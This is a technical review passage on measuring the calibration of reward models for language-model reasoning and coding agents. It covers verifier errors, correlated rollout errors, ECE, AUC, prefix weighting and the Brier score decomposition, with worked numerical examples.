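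A checker that never accepts wrong answers but randomly rejects 10% of correct ones underestimates the success rate. If the true rate on each problem is 0.9, the fraction of rollouts accepted, K/N, approaches 0.81 as the number of rollouts grows. More rollouts reduce the random variation in K/N but not this bias. Dividing K/N by 0.9, the share of correct answers the checker accepts, corrects the bias, and more rollouts make the corrected estimate more precise.

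Now suppose that the rejections come from ten problems with wrong reference answers. K/N approaches 0.9 on the other 90 problems and 0 on these ten. The average is still 0.81, but dividing by 0.9 now gives 1.0 for the sound problems and 0 for the faulty ones, so every estimate is wrong. More rollouts won't fix this, so someone has to inspect the reference answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) reach a related conclusion about reinforcement learning. They find that the data observed during training are generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts, so they add separate audits of correctness.

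A second paper, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, asks whether checker errors on several answers to the same prompt are independent. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, answered 24,998 math problems eight times each. The correlation between errors within a group of eight was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560. In survey statistics, a group of eight with this correlation is worth

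8 / (1 + 7 × 0.530) = 1.70

independent observations. The correlation was close to zero for answers with text units, 0.469 for fractions and 0.685 for square roots.

Eight rollouts from a single prefix still count as eight samples, rather than 1.70, if the rollouts are independent and the checker is fixed. Each one then passes with the same probability p, so the binomial formula for the precision of K/N still applies. The correlation arises when an evaluator pools problems with different error rates, and it matters for estimating a and b. An audit of 1,000 answers from 125 problems, eight from each, would give only about as much information as 212 independent answers. Labelling one answer to each of 1,000 problems would be far more informative.

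The figure of 0.530 may be weak evidence about checkers. Xin acknowledges that it could reflect differences in difficulty between problems, since a hard problem can produce eight errors without any direct link between them. The error measure also comes from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, not from the paper's 5,556 human labels, which were collected for another purpose. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the language model getting the same problem wrong repeatedly.

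### Testing an outcome model for code

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested calibration and two measures of ranking for an ORM that judges software engineering work. The model reads a trajectory, the full record of a coding agent's commands, their output and the final code change, and answers YES or NO to whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The labels for its roughly 100,000 training trajectories came from running tests.

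For the evaluation, a coding agent attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, which gave 16,000 trajectories per language model. The paper reports three numbers:

- Selection accuracy is the share of problems solved when the reward model picks the highest-scoring of the 32 attempts.
- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5.
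- ECE is the expected calibration error, here with scores grouped into ten bins.

Selection accuracy was not enough for the researchers' purposes, as an early experiment showed. Two reward models, A and B, improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but A had a higher AUC (0.764 vs. 0.669) and a lower ECE (0.077 vs. 0.210). When the researchers used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while the one trained with B collapsed.

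The experiment can't show that poor calibration caused the collapse, because B was also worse at separating successes from failures and the two models had different training data. A later comparison has the same weakness, since its "poorly calibrated" reward model was trained on 5,000 examples and also had a lower AUC.

The results for trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the problems with a single attempt, were:

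| Reward model | AUC | ECE | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

The three models have similar AUCs, but their ECEs differ by a factor of six. Using either older model to select among attempts gave slightly worse results than making a single attempt, even though both had AUCs well above 0.5. AUC is calculated across all problems, so a model can raise its AUC by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same problem. Length may also matter, since the SWE-Gym verifier processes at most 32,000 tokens and only 12.5% of trajectories fitted within that limit in a test of context lengths.

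The mix of training labels strongly affected calibration but had little effect on ranking. With two successful trajectories for every failed one, ECE on Qwen3-Coder-Max was 0.121, AUC 0.755 and selection accuracy 71.0%. With one success for every eight failures, ECE rose to 0.541, while AUC was 0.738 and selection accuracy 70.6%. Base rates explain much of the increase in ECE. A model that learned only the proportions of the second mix would score every attempt at 1/9, or 0.11. Since 67% of attempts succeed, its ECE would be 0.56, close to the measured 0.541. Base rates don't fully explain the results, because ECE did not rise steadily between these two mixes.

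Shum and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs all three properties. If the top-scoring attempt is wrong, the largest reward goes to a failure. When one attempt fails and another succeeds, the failed one scores higher in a fraction 1 − AUC of such pairs, and each of those pairs pushes the agent in the wrong direction. If scores are miscalibrated, the size of the reward is wrong. They also claim that calibrated scores give the same average training update as true labels would. This is too strong, because a model that gives every attempt the base rate is calibrated, but its constant reward produces an average update of zero, so the agent learns nothing. Scores must also distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, which is a better argument for reporting AUC as well as ECE.

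The ECE of 0.047 measures calibration against SWE-bench Verified's tests. At least 16% of the problems have faults, so the gap between passing those tests and being correct could easily be larger than 0.047. The result supports using the score to predict whether code passes the tests, but it is weaker evidence that the score predicts whether the code works.

### Unfinished programs

Tests of prefixes are harder to design for code than for math because programs, unlike most written math solutions, have no obvious steps. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, note that treating each line as a step can produce hundreds of steps. They instead prompt the language model to write separate functions and treat each function as a step. The main function comes first and calls helper functions that don't exist yet, so a checker usually can't run a prefix until it has been completed. *SciWalker*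 (2026) uses scientific coding problems divided into substeps, each with its own tests. Every substep therefore has clear boundaries and a label, but the label records whether that substep works, not whether the whole program will.

A reward that gives partial credit for passing some tests also differs from a probability of success. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains a code model with a reward of 0.6 + 0.4k/T for a program that produces output and passes k of T tests. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.96, although it fails under the usual rule that every test must pass. A score that predicts this reward well would be far too high as a probability of success. The fraction k/T is not the probability of passing every test either, so an evaluator has to define success before computing calibration.

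The compute needed for rollouts is the largest obstacle for coding agents. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), one attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem with the Nemotron 3 Ultra model used about 3.15 million tokens. Suppose an evaluator takes one attempt at each of the 500 problems, cuts it at ten points and runs eight rollouts from each point. If the average rollout is 45% as long as a full attempt, the 40,000 rollouts need about 57 billion tokens. The evaluator must also restore the files to their state at each cut. Yao and colleagues call such rollouts impractical for long tasks.

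No published study appears to test ECE on prefixes of code as Park and colleagues did on math. Yao and colleagues came closest when they scored unfinished attempts after 20, 40, 60 and 80 turns and measured how many problems the agent solved by continuing from the best-scoring ones. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the attempt with the higher score also had the better final outcome in only about 60–65% of pairs. Both measures assess ranking, so neither can show whether 80% of the attempts that score 0.8 go on to succeed. The method does not need calibrated scores, because it only compares unfinished attempts at the same problem, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the comparison.

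A calibration test on code prefixes would not need extra rollouts, because the final outcome of an attempt is already one rollout from each of its prefixes. An evaluator could score recorded attempts at several points, group similar scores, and compare the scores in each group with the share of attempts that eventually passed. One outcome per prefix isn't enough to measure the probability of success from any single prefix. Prefixes from the same attempt also share an outcome, so the test's precision would depend mainly on the number of problems and attempts.

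## Which problems, solutions and prefixes are tested

A PRM's calibration error depends partly on which prefixes it is tested on. Park et al. and Ma et al. both tested the raw scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions from the same six language models, and they reported expected calibration errors (ECE) ranging from 0.098 to 0.770. In the table, "solved" is the share of problems that a model solves with a single sample, as measured by Park et al.

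| Model that writes and completes the solutions | MATH500 solved | MATH500 ECE, Park and colleagues | MATH500 ECE, Ma and colleagues | AIME solved | AIME ECE, Park and colleagues | AIME ECE, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.440 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.575 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.388 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.617 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.283 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.684 |
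| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.171 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.564 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.211 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.765 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.188 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.770 |

### The completing model

On MATH500, the PRM's error is generally smaller for stronger language models. On their project page, Park and colleagues attribute this to PRM training solutions often coming from a strong model. The scores therefore reflect that model's chance of finishing correctly, and a weaker model makes more mistakes from the same point.

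This explanation doesn't fit the AIME results, where the order is almost reversed. Park and colleagues report the lowest ECE for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves almost nothing, and the highest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solves the most. Overestimates make up more than 96% of the squared error for every model on the AIME, so the ECE is close to the average score minus the average success rate. The average score must therefore be about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B's prefixes and at least 0.5 for R1-Qwen-7B's. The PRM seems to give low scores to much of the weak model's bad work, while the stronger model's failing solutions look convincing enough to score higher.

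The PRM also scores the weaker model's text lower on MATH500. The average score differs from the average success rate by at most the ECE, so if the prefixes succeed about as often as single samples do, the average score is at most 0.226 + 0.279 = 0.505 for Llama-3.2-1B and at least 0.799 − 0.098 = 0.701 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The scores reflect some, but not all, of the difference in ability between the two models.

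A prefix's score depends on its text, and its success rate depends on the model that completes it, so an evaluator has to report which model wrote the prefixes and which model completed them.

### Two results for the same PRM

Ma and colleagues report a higher ECE in every row of the table, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 on MATH500 and 1.5 to 2.4 on the AIME. The two papers rank the six models by the PRM's ECE in the same order on MATH500 and in a similar order on the AIME.

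The papers describe several differences between the tests:

| | Park and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems behind the MATH500 figures | the MATH500 benchmark | their training and validation questions, apparently 500 problems from the MATH training set |
| AIME problems | 60 | 90, at least for choosing among solutions |
| Score bins | number not stated | 12 of equal width |
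| Bare question | outside the definition of a prefix | a prefix with no steps |

The choice of bins can't explain the AIME results. Overestimates and underestimates in the same bin can cancel, so the ECE is never larger than the average absolute difference between score and success rate. That average is never larger than the square root of the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference. For R1-Qwen-7B, Park and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.414, whose square root is 0.644, so no choice of bins could give their data an ECE of 0.770. The same calculation rules out this explanation for the other five models.

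On MATH500 this limit is too loose to show whether the bins explain the difference between the two papers, but the bins probably did differ. Park and colleagues also report an ECE that weights every bin equally. For the raw scores on MATH500, it matches the ordinary ECE to four decimal places for all six models, as it would if every bin held the same number of prefixes. But the Brier score uses no bins, and for Llama-3.2-1B it is 0.352 in one paper and 0.241 in the other, so the bins can't explain the whole difference.

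The number of AIME problems can't explain the difference either. AIME has two tests of 15 problems each year, so 2024 and 2025 together have 60. Ma and colleagues count 60 for 2025 alone, which suggests that those problems may appear twice in their data. Even if all of the squared error that Park and colleagues found for R1-Qwen-7B came from 2025 problems, counting those problems twice would raise the Brier score from 0.414 to at most 0.59, below the 0.716 that Ma and colleagues report.

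For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, including bare questions would raise the ECE from 0.279 to about 0.30, well short of 0.440. The sampling formula allowed only about one attempt per bare question, which implies that the PRM scored most of them at about 0.99 or more. Those scores are about 0.76 too high, but Park and colleagues say that a typical solution has 20 or more steps, so bare questions would make up about one prefix in twenty.

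The most likely remaining explanation is that the two groups obtained different scores from the same PRM. Ma and colleagues say they used the prefixes and rollouts that Park and colleagues published. If so, the success rates were probably the same, and a larger error would have to come from higher scores or from a different selection or weighting of prefixes. A PRM's score can change with the prompt format, how the solution is divided into steps, and where the evaluator reads the output. Park and colleagues followed each PRM's official prompt format, while Ma and colleagues worked from stored hidden states, the PRM's internal representation of each prefix. Neither paper shows that this caused the difference. Comparing the raw scores for the same prefixes would test this directly, and would be easy if evaluators published scores with their rollouts.

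Until then, combining figures from the two papers is risky. Park and colleagues reduced the ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 from 0.279 to 0.094 by fine-tuning the PRM. The improvement would look nearly twice as large if it were measured from the other paper's baseline of 0.440.

### Counting prefixes, solutions or problems

Most solutions yield several prefixes, so the evaluator has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose a PRM gives every prefix of two problems a score of 0.9:

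| | Solutions | Prefixes per solution | Success probability of each prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Problem B | 2 | 30 | 0.3 |

The score is exactly right for problem A and 0.6 too high for problem B. All the scores are equal, so they fall into one bin, and the ECE is 0.6 times the weight of problem B.

- If every prefix counts equally, problem B has 60 of the 100 prefixes, and the ECE is 0.36.
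- If every solution counts equally, problem B has two of the ten solutions, and the ECE is 0.12.
- If every problem counts equally, problem B has half the weight, and the ECE is 0.30.

To give problems equal weight, an evaluator assigns each prefix the weight

w = 1 / (P × S × T),

where P is the number of problems, S is the number of solutions to this problem, and T is the number of prefixes from this solution. Each prefix of problem A then has a weight of 1/(2 × 8 × 5) = 1/80, and each prefix of problem B has a weight of 1/(2 × 2 × 30) = 1/120. The evaluator uses these weights for the average score and success rate in each bin, and for the bin's share of the total.

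The ECE formula in Park and colleagues weights every prefix in the dataset equally, so problems with long solutions have more influence on the result. Their design has eight solutions per problem, so weighting solutions equally would give the same result as weighting problems equally. These two weightings differ when an evaluator removes duplicate or unfinished solutions, because some problems then lose more solutions than others.

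The right weighting depends on how people will use the scores. A tool that displays a score after every step produces more scores for long solutions, so equal weight per prefix gives the average error its users see. For a system that sets one sampling budget per problem, each problem should get equal weight, and the test should include only the bare questions, since the system scores only those. The weights don't affect the rollouts, so evaluators can report results under several weightings without generating more text.

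### Separating the problems used for fitting and testing

Evaluators who only test a PRM's raw scores can use every problem they have, provided its developers did not train on them. If evaluators use rollout results to rescale the scores or fine-tune the PRM, they need to test it on problems that were not used for that.

Dividing the prefixes at random isn't enough. If each problem has 80 prefixes and the evaluator randomly picks 80% of all prefixes for fitting, about 64 prefixes from each problem go into the fitting data and about 16 into the test data. Most of the test prefixes then differ by only one step from a prefix in the fitting data, and all of them come from problems used for fitting.

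If prefixes of the same problem appear in both the training and test sets, a model can do well on the test by memorising problems. Suppose every prefix has a success probability of 0.9 in half the problems and 0.1 in the other half, and the model learns which half each problem belongs to. Its predictions for the test prefixes are exact, so its ECE is 0. If it can't tell the two kinds of problem apart when they are new, it may predict 0.9 or 0.1 at random. Each prediction is then given to an equal mix of the two kinds, so 50% of the prefixes succeed whichever value the model predicts, and the ECE is 0.4. Putting all the prefixes of a problem on the same side of the split exposes this failure.

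Ma and colleagues split their 500 problems this way, with 400 for training and 100 for validation, but their MATH500 figures pool both groups. They argue that calibration is a property of the learned scoring function as well as of its performance on new data. That is a reason to report results for both groups, but pooling them hides the result on new problems. If the mean squared error were 0.05 on the training problems and 0.20 on the validation problems, and all problems had equally many prefixes, the pooled figure would be 0.08. The researchers also apparently used the validation problems to decide when to stop training, so even those were not entirely new.

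Ma and colleagues did not change the PRM itself, so pooling doesn't affect the raw scores and can't explain why their baseline is higher. But it makes their MATH500 results after calibration hard to interpret. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE after calibration was 0.031 on MATH500 and 0.423 on the AIME, which was not part of the training data. The AIME is also much harder, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of reusing problems on the MATH500 result. Park and colleagues avoided the overlap by testing only on problems they had not used for fitting.

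### Prefixes selected by a search

Park and colleagues measured calibration on prefixes sampled without using the PRM. In beam search, by contrast, the PRM's scores determine which unfinished solutions continue. The version they tested extends each of eight unfinished solutions in eight ways, then keeps the eight highest-scoring of the resulting 64. To save computation, they made this selection only every five steps, or roughly five times per solution.

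A PRM can be calibrated on all the candidates and still overestimate the ones that the search keeps. Suppose the search has 64 candidates for each of two problems:

| | True success probability | Candidates scored 0.8 | Candidates scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 0.1 | 8 | 56 |
| Easy problem | 0.9 | 56 | 8 |

The candidates that score 0.8 have an average success probability of (8 × 0.1 + 56 × 0.9)/64 = 0.8, and those that score 0.2 have an average of 0.2, so the scores are calibrated. The search then keeps eight candidates from each problem, all with a score of 0.8. Half of the kept candidates have a success probability of 0.1 and half have 0.9. Their average is 0.5, so the PRM overestimates their success by 0.3.

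This happens because the search keeps the same number of candidates from each problem, while most of the high scores come from the easy one. With independently sampled candidates, the first selection would do no harm if the scores were calibrated within each problem. Later selections may still do harm, because the search extends text that the PRM has already scored highly, which free sampling may rarely produce.

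A search guided by a poor PRM can do worse than no search. R1-Llama-8B solves 67% of MATH500 problems with one sample. When Park and colleagues ran beam search with ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, the model solved only 35% of the first 100 problems. They ran the search once, and a PRM that also picks the final answer can reject correct solutions, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the selected prefixes alone. But it shows that the success rate under free sampling can be a poor guide to the success rate under search.

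The evaluator must also decide how to complete the selected prefixes. If the language model finishes them by ordinary sampling, the success probability has the same meaning as before. If the search continues instead, the completion policy includes the PRM and its selection rule, so each rollout must run the rest of the search.

An evaluator can test a PRM's scores on selected prefixes by saving the eight prefixes that remain after each selection and sampling completions from them. With 500 problems, five selections per problem and eight completions per prefix, this takes 500 × 5 × 8 × 8 = 160,000 completions, half as many as in the earlier example with freely sampled prefixes. But each PRM selects different prefixes, so the evaluator needs new completions for every PRM.

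## The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between scores and results. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". For n items with scores s₁ to sₙ and targets t₁ to tₙ, it is

B = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The target is 1 or 0 for a single outcome, and K/N for a prefix with several rollouts.

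Suppose an evaluator runs one rollout from a prefix that succeeds with probability p, and the PRM's score is s. The squared error is (1 − s)² if the rollout succeeds and s² if it fails, so its expected value is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the score, and (s − p)² is smallest when s = p, so the expected Brier score is lowest only when the score equals the true success probability. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) explains that statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The mean absolute error lacks this property. If p = 0.6, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s, which is smallest at s = 1, so a model that minimised it would report every 60% chance as a certainty.

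### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts. The derivation below follows *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). Put all items with the same score into one group. Let sₖ be the score in group k, wₖ the share of all items that the group contains, oₖ its success rate, and o the success rate of the whole set. Within a group, the mean squared error is

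oₖ(1 − sₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)sₖ² = (sₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) over the groups equals o(1 − o) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)². Substituting this gives

B = Σ wₖ(sₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o),

or reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the scores are from the success rates, so a calibrated model has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies from one score to another. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is the same for every model tested on the same outcomes.

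Suppose a model scores 100 solutions at 0.8, and 60 of them are correct. It scores another 100 at 0.2, and 20 of those are correct. The base rate is 0.4.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.2 − 0.2)² | 0.02 |
| Resolution | ½(0.6 − 0.4)² + ½(0.2 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 | 0.22 |

Calculating the Brier score directly gives the same result. The squared errors add up to 28 for the solutions that score 0.8 and 16 for those that score 0.2, and 44/200 = 0.22.

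Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that reliability and resolution are also differences between Brier scores. If the evaluator rescales the scores by replacing each one with the success rate of its group (0.6 or 0.2), the Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.20. This drop of 0.02 is the reliability, which is the improvement available from rescaling. Giving every solution a score of 0.4 would produce a Brier score of 0.24, which is the uncertainty. The rescaled scores have a Brier score 0.04 lower than that, and this difference is the resolution. Rescaling doesn't change the resolution as long as different scores stay different.

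### Equal Brier scores, different uses

Two models can have the same Brier score and be useful for different things. Suppose half of a set of solutions are correct. Model A scores every correct solution 0.9 and every wrong one 0.7, while Model B scores everything 0.5. Both have a Brier score of 0.25. Model A is miscalibrated but can be used to pick out the correct solutions, whereas Model B gives the right average probability of correctness but can't rank one solution above another.

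| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In best-of-N selection, model A picks a correct solution whenever there is one, and model B picks at random. Model B correctly predicts that 50% of the solutions in a batch will pass, while model A's prediction of 80% is far too high. A developer with some labelled solutions can correct model A's scores by mapping 0.9 to 1 and 0.7 to 0, but rescaling can't fix model B because it gives correct and wrong solutions the same score.

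Reporting only the total hides this difference, so the three parts are worth publishing too. But even high resolution doesn't guarantee good selection, because resolution, like AUC, also increases when a model recognises easy problems.

### Rollout rates as targets

With N independent rollouts from a prefix, the target K/N has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. Write the error as (s − p) − (K/N − p) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because K/N is right on average, which leaves

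E[(s − K/N)²] = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

A perfect score has s = p, so its expected Brier score is p(1 − p)/N. This is the noise floor.

| Rollouts per prefix | Perfect score of 0.5 | Perfect score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 16 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

Brier scores from studies with different numbers of rollouts are therefore not comparable. Park and colleagues used eight rollouts per prefix, so noise can add as much as 0.031 to their Brier scores. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, used 16 for prefixes of problems with images, so noise can add as much as 0.016. The difference between these limits is small next to the Brier score of 0.209 that Qiao and colleagues report for a standard PRM, and the two studies differ more in their problems and language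 models. But it matters for models with small errors. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned their PRM, its Brier score on MATH500 for Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.241 to 0.069. Noise can account for at most 13% of the first score and 45% of the second. A study that used single outcomes would be much harder to compare with either of these, since noise could add as much as 0.25 to its Brier score.

The number of rollouts also changes the uncertainty term. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes the decomposition with expectations, and in that form it works for any target T:

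B = E[(S − E[T | S])²] − Var(E[T | S]) + Var(T).

For a single outcome, Var(T) is o(1 − o). For a rollout rate, it is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N, which is usually smaller. Suppose half the prefixes in a set have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The uncertainty, Var(T), is 0.25 with one rollout, 0.171 with eight, and 0.16 with unlimited rollouts. Against eight rollouts, a constant score of 0.5 therefore has a Brier score of 0.171 and beats a PRM with a Brier score of 0.20. An evaluator who used o(1 − o) = 0.25 as the constant's Brier score would wrongly conclude that the PRM was better. Reliability and resolution do not depend on N, at least in large samples, because the average of K/N at each score equals the average of p for any N.

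### Removing the rollout noise

With at least two rollouts per prefix, an evaluator can subtract the noise without knowing p. The corrected squared error for a prefix is

(s − K/N)² − (K/N)(1 − K/N)/(N − 1).

To check that this is right on average, start from E[(K/N)²] = p² + p(1 − p)/N. Then

E[(K/N)(1 − K/N)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/N = p(1 − p)(N − 1)/N.

Dividing by N − 1 gives p(1 − p)/N, which is the noise term, so the expected value of the corrected error is (s − p)².

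The smallest numerical test uses two rollouts and a perfect score of 0.5. Half the time, both rollouts succeed or both fail, so the squared error is 0.25 and the correction is 0. The rest of the time, one succeeds and one fails, so the squared error is 0 and the correction is 0.25. The squared error minus the correction therefore averages 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0, as it should for a perfect score.

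Corrected errors for single prefixes can be negative, as in this example. Evaluators must keep these negative values, because setting them to zero would bring the bias back. The earlier score of 0.95 for a prefix with six successes in eight, which looked 0.20 too high, has a squared error of 0.040. The correction is 0.75 × 0.25/7 = 0.027, which leaves 0.013. The corrected value means little for one prefix, but its average over thousands of prefixes is a sound estimate of the mean squared distance between score and success probability. Studies with different N can then be compared, provided their problems and completion policies match.

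### What bins leave out

Murphy's formula is exact when every item in a group has the same score. Reward models produce scores such as 0.8137 that may never occur twice, so evaluators put similar scores into bins and use each bin's average. The three parts then no longer add up to the Brier score. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe derive what is missing. The mean squared error in a bin is the squared difference between its average score and its success rate, plus the variance of s − t within the bin. Expanding that variance gives two extra terms:

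B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − C,

where V is the average variance of the scores within bins and C is twice the average covariance between scores and targets within bins.

A reward model gives 50 solutions a score of 0.6, and 30 of them are correct. It gives another 50 a score of 0.9, and 45 of them are correct. The scores are calibrated, and the Brier score is ½(0.24) + ½(0.09) = 0.165. If all 100 solutions go into one bin, the average score and the success rate are both 0.75, so reliability and resolution are both 0, and the three parts add up to the uncertainty, 0.1875. Each score is 0.15 from the average, so the variance of the scores is V = 0.15² = 0.0225. The success rates of the two groups match their scores, so the covariance between score and correctness is also 0.0225, and C is twice that, 0.045. Adding V and subtracting C gives the Brier score, 0.1875 + 0.0225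 − 0.045 = 0.165.

Stephenson and colleagues tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than usual. With few bins, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score of 0.19. The extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer and shrank as the number of bins grew.

Statisticians disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because rescaling can't easily remove them. In the example this gives a resolution of 0 − 0.0225 + 0.045 = 0.0225, the same as without bins. Siegert's method of score differences puts them into reliability, which becomes 0.165 − 0.1875 = −0.0225. The negative value means that replacing the scores with the bin's success rate made them worse. In that case Siegert keeps the original scores and sets the reliability to 0. For reward models, adding the terms to resolution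 seems more natural, since the lost information is the model's ability to separate items within a bin. Either way, the evaluator should compute the Brier score itself from the original scores, which requires no bins.

### Small groups

A second problem is that each group has a limited number of items, so chance moves its success rate away from its score, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a reliability above zero. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, find that the standard formulas overestimate reliability, underestimate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. They also show that no decomposition can be free of bias, and propose one with less bias.

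With nₖ items in group k and n in total, their correction subtracts

D = Σ (nₖ/n) × oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

from reliability. It also subtracts D from resolution, and then adds o(1 − o)/(n − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty. The total stays the same. The formula for D has the same shape as the rollout correction, with items in a group in place of rollouts from a prefix.

In the example with 200 solutions, D is 0.002, and reliability falls from 0.020 to 0.018. If each group had only ten solutions, with six correct in one group and two in the other, the uncorrected reliability would still be 0.020, but D would be 0.022 and the corrected reliability would be −0.002, so chance alone could produce all of the apparent miscalibration.

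The correction doesn't remove the random error, which can be larger than the bias. Siegert (2013) simulated 100 samples of 250 forecasts with a true reliability of 0.034. The standard estimate was 0.003 too high on average, and the corrected one was 0.001 too low. But both varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.012.

The correction needs two adjustments for PRMs. If the targets are rollout rates, the sample variance of K/N in the group, divided by nₖ, should replace oₖ(1 − oₖ)/(nₖ − 1). The correction also assumes that items are independent, but prefixes from the same problem are not. The success rate of a group of 100 prefixes from five problems is much less certain than the formula assumes, so D is too small.

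### Grouping loss

Suppose a reward model gives 100 prefixes a score of 0.5, and 50 of them succeed when each is rolled out once. The Brier score is 0.25 and its reliability term is 0, whether every prefix has a success probability of 0.5 or half are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail. In the second case, every score differs from the prefix's true success probability by 0.5.

The error in the second case is grouping loss, which arises when items with the same score have different success probabilities. Let C = E[p | S] be the average success probability at a given score. Then

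E[(S − p)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − p)²].

The first term on the right is reliability, and the second is grouping loss, which is the variance of p among items with the same score. The Brier score against rollout targets also includes the noise term E[p(1 − p)]/N.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) showed in *Beyond calibration* how to estimate grouping loss when each item has only one outcome. They split items with similar scores into regions according to the network's internal representation, then compare success rates between regions. This gives only a lower bound, because success probabilities may also vary within a region. Most of the 15 image classifiers they tested on paintings, toys and other unusual pictures had substantial grouping loss, and rescaling the scores did not reduce it. In a language model that sorted questions by topic, they found grouping loss on topics it had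 not seen in training but no evidence of it on familiar ones. None of these were reward models, but the results are a reason to expect reward models to have more grouping loss on unfamiliar problems.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that success probabilities are hard to estimate except in special settings, such as those with several labels per item. Repeated rollouts from a prefix provide those labels, and two per prefix are enough to estimate the variance of p, the prefix's success probability. If the two rollouts are independent, both succeed with probability p², so the share of prefixes with two successes estimates the average of p². Subtracting the square of the overall success rate gives the variance of p.

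| 100 prefixes that score 0.5 | Both rollouts succeed | One succeeds | Neither succeeds | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Half have p = 0.9, half p = 0.1 | 41 | 18 | 41 | 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 |
| Half have p = 1, half p = 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

The counts are expected values. In the middle row, the estimate of 0.16 would have a standard error of about 0.02 if each prefix came from a different problem. With more than two rollouts per prefix, the evaluator takes the sample variance of K/N among prefixes with the same score and subtracts the average of (K/N)(1 − K/N)/(N − 1). The rollouts that Park and colleagues published are enough for this calculation.

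Binning makes grouping loss look larger than it is. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, suppose the items are prefixes and each one's success probability equals its score. The true grouping loss is 0, but if both scores fall in the same bin, the variance of p in that bin is 0.0225. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for this by fitting a smooth curve of success rate against score and subtracting the curve's variance within each bin. Narrower bins also reduce the error.

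Pooling results from several completing models also adds grouping loss, because the PRM gives a prefix the same score whichever model continues it. In the earlier example of two models with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99, the loss for the prefix is at least 0.195² = 0.038, however good the PRM is. Testing each completing model separately avoids this added loss.

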